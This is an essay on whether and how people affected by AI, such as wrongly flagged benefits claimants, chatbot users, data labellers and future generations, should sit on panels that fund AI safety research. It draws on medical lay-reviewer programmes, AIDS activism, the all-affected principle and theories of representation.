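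At Irvine, a six-hour course, which 19 community leaders attended, has replaced the hour by phone. UCI ICTS reports in *Community Reviewers Program at UCI* (2023) that the leaders have become more confident about speaking to scientists, and that the scientists value what they add. Irvine and four other American centres have since built a shared training programme into their pilot grants, according to SC CTSI's *Community Reviewer Training Program*. Scientists themselves get little preparation. In a survey of 258 reviewers of biomedical grants, which *Reviewer training to assess knowledge translation in funding applications is long overdue* cites, only 9 per cent had received formal training in the task. A course for the whole panel, unlike one for lay members alone, could teach scientists how to respond to a lay member's objection.

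The amount of reading can be too much for even a well-prepared reviewer. Cystic Fibrosis Canada recruited eight people who have the disease or whose children do, and gave them an evening of training. They then spent several hours a day for over two weeks on 19 proposals, most more than 70 pages long, before three days of meetings. At three hours a day, that is more than 40 hours of preparation, roughly what the Defense Department expects of its consumer reviewers. Few people with a job and a sick child can spare that much time, so the workload limits who can serve.

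Late papers make this worse, as the advisers to Public Voices in AI found, because people with fixed working hours can't free up a weekend at short notice. Shorter proposals could help. A lay member could read Forge AHEAD's four pages and a summary in an evening, though reviewers of a large clinical trial or a complex AI system would need more detail.

Payment can also help. People who refused to review in Irvine's 2016 experiment mainly cited lack of time, and ten proposals got no community score because reviewers who had agreed to read them didn't finish. The centre now pays community reviewers for each application as well as each meeting, which suits the work better than a flat attendance fee because reviewers spend most of their hours reading at home. If the share of unfinished reviews has fallen since 2016, that would be some evidence that payment or better training works.

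These remedies help lay members cope with the existing system. Van Bekkum and Hilton saw little sign that funders were adapting their decision-making to the public, and a well-trained, well-paid member may still have no influence. To guard against tokenism, a funder has to decide in advance how lay opinions can affect its decisions. It might guarantee a full discussion of any proposal with strong lay support, whatever the scientists' first scores. *Lessons learned from ten years* describes a research network in the American West that already discusses every application regardless of its first score, although it does so to give applicants better feedback. The funder could also publish how many awards lay members changed in each round.

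### Asking before the call

Community reviewers in Illinois and the patients on the panel also wanted more research on life after cancer and on reducing risk. No change to the meeting could fix this, because few researchers had applied to do that work.

In 2026, some European research organisations were considering involving communities earlier. *Fostering co-creation of research programmes* (April 2026), from CoARA, the coalition for reforming research assessment, suggests that funders design their calls with the communities concerned, so that the research addresses problems that underserved groups face. It presents this as an idea for CoARA's members to try and gives no results showing whether such calls attract different proposals.

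This gives communities less formal power than a seat on the panel, but it would have suited the Illinois patients, who could have asked for studies of survivorship before anyone wrote an application. CoARA also recommends consulting researchers from these communities, including those whose applications have failed. These researchers may know of good projects that the previous call excluded.

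## Who can speak for people affected by AI

A breast cancer survivor on a Defense Department panel has had the disease that the panel funds research on. Her diagnosis is a medical fact, many thousands of women have had the same disease, and an advocacy group can nominate her. AI safety research deals with a wide range of harms, including some that have never happened. A funder that wanted a comparable member on its panel would first have to decide which harm that person should have experienced.

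### Four candidates

The closest equivalent is probably someone whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud. Something specific happened to her, and an appeal may have established that the system was wrong. But many people in her position never learn that software was involved. A funder can recruit only those who found out, often because they appealed or had a lawyer. These people may be better at dealing with officials than most people the system flagged.

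The case of a family harmed by a chatbot is less clear. If a teenager confides in a chatbot for months and then harms himself, his parents may have the whole conversation, and the Defense Department's panels already accept patients' relatives. But a biopsy can establish that a woman has cancer, whereas the panel may be reviewing proposals to study whether chatbots cause such crises at all. A funder that seats the parents as victims has partly answered that question in advance. It could instead recruit people who relied on a chatbot during a crisis, without requiring proof that the chatbot caused it, and would then also hear from some who thought the chatbot had helped. Parents who are suing a company that pays into the fund would have a conflict of interest.

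Data labellers rate models' answers or sort violent and abusive material, and developers train models on the results. The material may distress them, but they also learn things that outside researchers may not know, such as which instructions are so vague that two careful people would rate the same answer differently. Many alignment methods depend on such ratings, so a labeller may have more to add to a technical panel than anyone else affected by AI. *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) reports that some researchers already count labelling as a form of public participation, which shows that people can be called participants while having little power. However, a labeller might have signed a confidentiality agreement, and she may most want better pay, which no research grant would give her.

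For a catastrophe, a funder could fill the seat by drawing lots among people now alive, but not among the unborn. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, accepts that a spokesperson for future generations might improve decisions, but denies that this counts as participation, because the unborn cannot authorise anyone to act for them. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation*, argues that we cannot affect people several generations from now, so leaving them out of a decision wrongs nobody. Many researchers who worry about human extinction would find that hard to accept, since the loss of future generations is a large part of their concern.

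People affected by AI in different ways could not stand in for one another on a panel. Each might reasonably put a different project first if asked to choose among a study of appeals against automated decisions, a trial of crisis warnings in chatbots, a study of instructions for labellers and a method for detecting deception by advanced models.

### A say for everyone affected

Under what political theorists call the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the idea to a maxim of Roman law and its modern use to the political scientist Robert Dahl. Theorists usually apply the principle to governments, but Saunders-Hastings and Reich, in *Philanthropy and the All-Affected Principle*, extend it to grants.

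Saunders-Hastings and Reich distinguish between considering people's interests and giving those people power. A foundation can study what its beneficiaries need and still decide everything itself. They think this is disrespectful even when the results are good, because the foundation claims to act for people's benefit while treating them as poor judges of what benefits them.

The Gates Foundation's programme on HIV and AIDS in Botswana began in 2000. By 2005 deaths from AIDS had fallen significantly, but more women were dying from causes related to pregnancy, and more children were dying too. Critics suspected that higher salaries in HIV work had drawn doctors away from ordinary care. If they were right, the grants affected pregnant women who had no connection with HIV, and a panel of HIV patients would not have included those women.

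Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) raises a deeper version of this problem, which is that often nobody can say whom a decision affects until it has been made. Suppose a panel can fund either a study of welfare software, which would change things for benefits claimants, or a study of chatbots, which would change things for chatbot users. If only people whose situation actually changes deserve a vote, the funder must know which study will be chosen before it can invite the voters, even though both groups plainly have an interest in the choice.

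Goodin therefore includes everyone whom a decision could possibly affect. Since a funder could spend the same money on almost anything, this would give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world" (quoted in Lagerspetz). Goodin admits that this is impractical and asks for the nearest workable arrangement. Lagerspetz replies that nobody has a way to measure how near an arrangement is to the ideal. For example, adding a claimant to a panel of scientists gives more people a voice, but if chatbot users still have none, it isn't clear that the panel is closer to the ideal.

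Goodin and Lagerspetz also disagree about including people with nothing at stake. Goodin thinks this does no harm, because their votes would be random and cancel out. On a small panel, they cancel out only roughly. If 15 of 17 members vote at random between two projects and two affected members vote together, the affected pair's choice wins about 70 per cent of the time. Lagerspetz raises the more serious objection that people without a real stake still vote on prejudices and trivial interests. Scientists on a funding panel have firm opinions too, and nine who agree can outvote the pair every time.

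In a chapter of Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), Goodin has since suggested that a state whose laws affect distant people only in certain areas could give them a vote on those areas alone. A funder could use this idea more easily, for example by giving claimants a vote on its call for research into automated decisions but not on its call for cryptography research.

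Other theorists would vary the size of the vote. Angell and Huseby's *The All Affected Principle* discusses giving people more weight the more a decision affects them, and also giving everyone an equal amount of voting power to divide among decisions as they like. On a panel, the second approach might mean giving each lay member 20 points to spread over the proposals. The labeller could put all of hers on one project she understands well and would not have to pretend to have a view on the rest.

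### A claim that others may reject

A funder that knows which groups to include must still choose individuals, and wrongly accused claimants, for example, have not elected anyone to speak for them. Saward (2006) argues in *The Representative Claim* that representation does not depend on elections alone. Someone claims that a person stands for a group, and an audience accepts or rejects the claim. Every such claim includes a selective picture of the group.

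When a funder says that a panel member speaks for people harmed by algorithms, it makes a claim about those people as well as about her, for instance that they want fairer software. Some of them may want the welfare office to stop using software altogether. Saward points out that such claims can silence the people they describe, because listeners think they have already heard from those people.

The remedy is to let those people dispute who speaks for them. In *Making Representations*, Saward argues that constituents should judge whether someone represents them, and that outside theorists have no authority to decide for them. By the same reasoning, neither does the funder. But most claimants will never learn that a research panel exists, so their silence doesn't show that they accept the member who speaks for them. A funder could at least publish members' names and relevant experience, as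 the Digital Freedom Fund does for its Peer Group, and invite claimants' organisations to object or suggest a successor. However, some people will not want to be named, because strangers would then know that an office once accused them of fraud.

Saward's account also applies to scientists. A researcher who asks for money to protect humanity from advanced AI is claiming to know what a very large group needs. Future generations, unlike people alive today, cannot dispute what a self-appointed spokesperson says they need.

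### How AIDS activists gained credibility

The campaign that won breast cancer survivors their seats took its inspiration from AIDS activists, who had already gained votes on committees of scientists. Epstein (1995), in *The Construction of Lay Expertise*, studied how they did it. By the mid-1990s activists were full voting members of the NIH committees that oversaw AIDS drug development. Those committees supervised clinical trials, so their work was much closer to patients than most alignment research is to the public.

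Epstein describes four tactics, the most important of which was learning the science. Mark Harrington, who had studied German art and film and was writing film scripts, stayed up one night listing the words he would need to know, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary for other activists. A virologist recalled that Harrington's first lecture to the researchers was full of mistakes, but that he later became an important contributor.

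The activists also established themselves as the organised voice of patients. Demonstrations at two federal agencies, with more than 1,000 protesters each, made officials pay attention. Activists could also influence whether patients joined trials and followed the rules, and researchers needed patients to do both.

The third tactic was to combine moral and scientific arguments. Activists said that trials should include women, drug users and members of ethnic minorities because everyone deserved access to new treatments, and because results from middle-class white men might not hold for other patients. Both arguments also support including speakers of minority languages in safety tests of AI models.

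Finally, activists took sides in existing scientific disputes. Some researchers wanted trials with very similar patients, to get clean data, while others wanted trials that resembled ordinary medical practice. Terry Sutton, an activist at risk of going blind, could not join a trial because he had already taken another drug for the same condition. Activists backed the researchers who wanted trials closer to ordinary practice, so they had scientific allies from the start. Lay members could do the same in AI safety, where researchers disagree about how much tests under artificial conditions reveal about a system in everyday use.

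The rest may not transfer well. Epstein notes that outsiders can influence medicine more easily than sciences that are less public and less applied. The leading activists were mostly well-educated white men from communities with money and political contacts, and few benefits claimants have those advantages. An alignment researcher can train and test a model without any claimant's cooperation. Labellers are the exception, because some of this research would stop if they refused to work.

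Even after the activists succeeded, it was unclear whom they represented. One of them, who later trained as a doctor, told Epstein, "I never represented people with AIDS. I represented activists." Harrington's education made him persuasive to virologists but less typical of the patients he spoke for. A funder that selects people who can argue with machine learning researchers should expect a similar trade-off.

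### A proposal for American computing panels

In May 2023 the Computing Community Consortium, which develops ideas for American computing research with support from the NSF, held a workshop for 53 people from 43 organisations. About half were computing researchers, and the others were advocates or members of communities that AI systems had seriously affected. *Community Driven Approaches to Research in Technology & Society CCC Workshop Report* (Venkatasubramanian, Gebru and colleagues, 2024) includes the clearest American proposal for putting affected people on panels that fund computing research. It covers present social harms, such as surveillance and automated welfare decisions, but not catastrophic risk.

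Funding agencies already look for reviewers from different institutions, levels of seniority and research backgrounds. In a few lines, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues argue that agencies should look for community expertise in the same way. The comparison is shrewd because an agency could agree without creating a new committee or changing the law.

Other recommendations might matter more. Under them, community members would help write calls for proposals, and could lead or jointly lead projects. Reviewers would also score community participation and leadership, and give them about as much weight as scientific merit. That criterion would affect every reviewer's marks, even on a panel with no lay member. It would suit a study of welfare software, but an agency that applied it to mathematical work on alignment would penalise good projects for lacking partners they don't need.

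The participants knew a good deal about tokenism. One described an organisation that researchers had listed as a partner in a proposal without ever contacting it. Another had done an unpaid review of an academic paper about sex workers and explained the harm the paper could do. The paper was published without any of the suggested changes, and the reviewer had no way to object. Someone on a funding panel could easily end up in the same position, contributing reviews but having no power over the result.

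Given that experience, the proposal for panels is surprisingly vague. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues do not specify how many seats community members should have, whether they should vote, how an agency should choose them or how it should handle conflicts of interest. An agency could satisfy the recommendation by asking one person for written comments. They do insist that community members be paid, and they warn agencies against treating a few people as the voice of a whole group.

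Their discussions show why that warning matters. Some research aims to make social media work better in minority languages, but some participants wanted their communities to use the large platforms less. Participants also said that communities often already know the harms and want money to address them, yet Venkatasubramanian and colleagues elsewhere defend research that only maps harms. Both positions are reasonable, but a community reviewer with one vote would have to choose between them.

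No American agency appears to have announced community seats on its computing panels in response to the proposal. The NSF could have made changes without announcing them, since it does not name the reviewers of particular proposals. The organisers had avoided inviting people from government so that participants could speak freely, and the list of participants includes nobody from the NSF, so the proposal may have lacked a supporter inside the agency. The following year the NSF was cancelling grants. The workshop also brought no money, and an agency could ignore its advice without consequence. The breast cancer coalition had secured money from Congress before it won survivors a vote on the science.

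### Whose risks get the money

People who want safer AI disagree about which dangers deserve funding, and this larger disagreement would remain even if agencies accepted the idea of community reviewers.

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) calls for a wider range of people to study existential risk and for more democratic control over the field's policy recommendations. It objects to the "techno-utopian approach", which Cremer and Kemp (2024) say dominates the field. This approach defines an existential catastrophe as the loss of an enormous amount of future value. The definition assumes that total welfare is what matters, that technology should take humanity beyond its present limits, and that the far future counts for a great deal. Under this definition, humanity could survive indefinitely and still suffer an existential catastrophe by missing a much grander future. Most people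 do not share these values. A small group that uses them to decide which dangers count is making a political choice for everyone else and presenting it as research.

One reply is that majorities have often been wrong, including about slavery, and that someone has to fund ideas before they are popular. A funder looking for neglected problems would miss many of them if most people had to agree first. This is a good argument against putting every grant to a popular vote, but a much weaker one against asking citizens to comment on a definition, since nobody would have to follow the majority. Another reply is that work on keeping control of AI doesn't depend on the contested values, since even people who care only about those alive today have reason to support it. That is true of much of the Alignment Project's research, but a funder who believes it should be willing to justify its priorities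 to people who reject the grander vision.

Another criticism is that safety research must include the harms people already suffer. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023) that a purely technical agenda cannot make AI safe, because the danger also depends on the institutions and people around a system. Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reviewed the literature for *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) and found that much of it already deals with practical problems in existing systems. The strongest form of the argument is that present failures are evidence about future ones. If a welfare office ignores thousands of complaints about faulty software, it is unwise to assume that the authorities will notice and correct a far more capable system in time.

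Defenders of specialised funds can accept all of this and still argue that a fund may support only work on catastrophic risk, just as a cancer charity does not have to fund research on heart disease. Some present harms also need lawyers, inspectors or a change in the law more than research, as the workshop participants who wanted action on known harms implied. But specialisation is a poor excuse if every large fund chooses catastrophic risk, and a fund that describes its subject as AI safety in general should either cover present harms or state clearly that it doesn't.

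Critics of lay panels worry that a panel drawn only from people already harmed by AI might steadily move money away from research on catastrophes that have not yet occurred. People who have been harmed can organise and describe what happened to them, but a future catastrophe has no victims yet who could sit on a panel. Similarly, residents of towns that have flooded would be a poor choice to divide a budget for every kind of disaster. Nobody would need to act selfishly in either case, because people naturally give weight to what they know.

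Medical evidence offers mild reassurance that affected people will support research unlikely to help them personally. In 1995, breast cancer survivors voted much as scientists did, mostly on laboratory research that was more likely to help later patients than themselves. But those later patients would have the same disease. A claimant who votes for research on loss of control over AI has to put an entirely different problem ahead of her own, and no study shows how often people would do that.

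A funder can avoid much of the conflict by setting aside one sum for present harms and another for catastrophic risk, so that claimants' votes on the first cannot reduce the second. Separate budgets would also help with the complaint that technical proposals leave lay members little to judge. At its strongest, that complaint is about the relevance of their experience, not their intelligence. Harrington could learn virology, and a claimant could learn machine learning, but having suffered from bad software would still not help her decide which of two proofs is more likely to work. She could contribute more on tests, monitoring and ways to correct mistakes, which the first budget would mostly cover.

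Someone would still have to divide the money between the two budgets. Claimants have a stake in one budget and alignment researchers in the other, which may fund their salaries. Citizens chosen by lot are exposed to both kinds of harm, and most have no career in either field, so this may be the decision they are best suited to make.
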